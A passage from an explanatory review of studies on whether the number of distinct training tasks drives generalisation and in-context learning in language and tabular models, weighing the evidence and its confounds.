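Evidence from language models is limited, and none of the studies below establishes a threshold in the number of tasks. Most start from a pretrained model that may already be able to learn in context, so they measure the effect of adding tasks, not how many tasks in-context learning requires. Researchers also have no formula for the memorising predictor on text, so they can't check whether a model's predictions differ from it.

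*WorkFactory* (2026) reports results for language-model agents trained on up to 110,000 work tasks and scored on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. One model's rating rose from 879 to 1,565 points. The first 5,000 tasks added 447 points, and the last 35,000 added only 13. The gains shrank with no sign of a threshold, but the amount of training data grew along with the number of tasks, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

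The mixture of data can matter more than its quantity. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) continued the pretraining of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model that tended to copy a similar ending from the prompt when the correct answer required something new. Adding 3% synthetic practice data reversed this tendency within the first 50 million tokens, while a billion tokens of training with natural passages that defined a term and later used it did not. The comparison varied the kind of data, not the number of tasks.

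The closest equivalent to a task pool in real data comes from tables, where researchers can count the tasks. A table with k columns contains on the order of k × 2ᵏ tasks, because one can choose any column to predict and any combination of the others to predict it from. Ten columns give about 10,000. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026)

 describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers kept the rows and columns of each table fixed and increased the number of training tasks from 5 to tens of thousands. Accuracy on other datasets rose from barely better than guessing to good. This separates the number of tasks from the amount of data better than the language studies do. But many of the tasks share most of their columns, so the count probably overstates their diversity.

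*Facts in Stats* (2025) used artificial text and varied how many sentence templates each fact appeared in. Models trained with very few templates failed on at least some tests outside the training distribution, while more templates could slow down training. Much of the failure seemed to come from the vectors that represent words. When the researchers inserted those vectors from a model trained on diverse text, the rest of the network could learn a general solution even from text with few templates. However, a template is a way of wording a fact, not a task in the sense used in the regression experiments.

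*InternBootcamp* (2025) trained language models by reinforcement learning on 8 to 512 reasoning tasks, with the same number of training steps each time. Scores on its own benchmark rose almost in proportion to the number of tasks. This steady rise shows no sign of a threshold, and it could also occur if each added task mainly improved scores on similar benchmark tasks. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) also reports steady gains from larger training sets, but counts individual instructions, many of which may belong to the same task.

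The question arose before these studies, in the original work on instruction tuning. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes, researchers trained a language model on instructions and responses from 62 datasets, leaving out one type of task, such as translation, and then tested the model on it. The training did not help small models on new types of task, and the researchers suggested that the training tasks had used up all of these models' capacity. This is the reverse of the capacity hypothesis for regression, in which limited capacity favours generalising.
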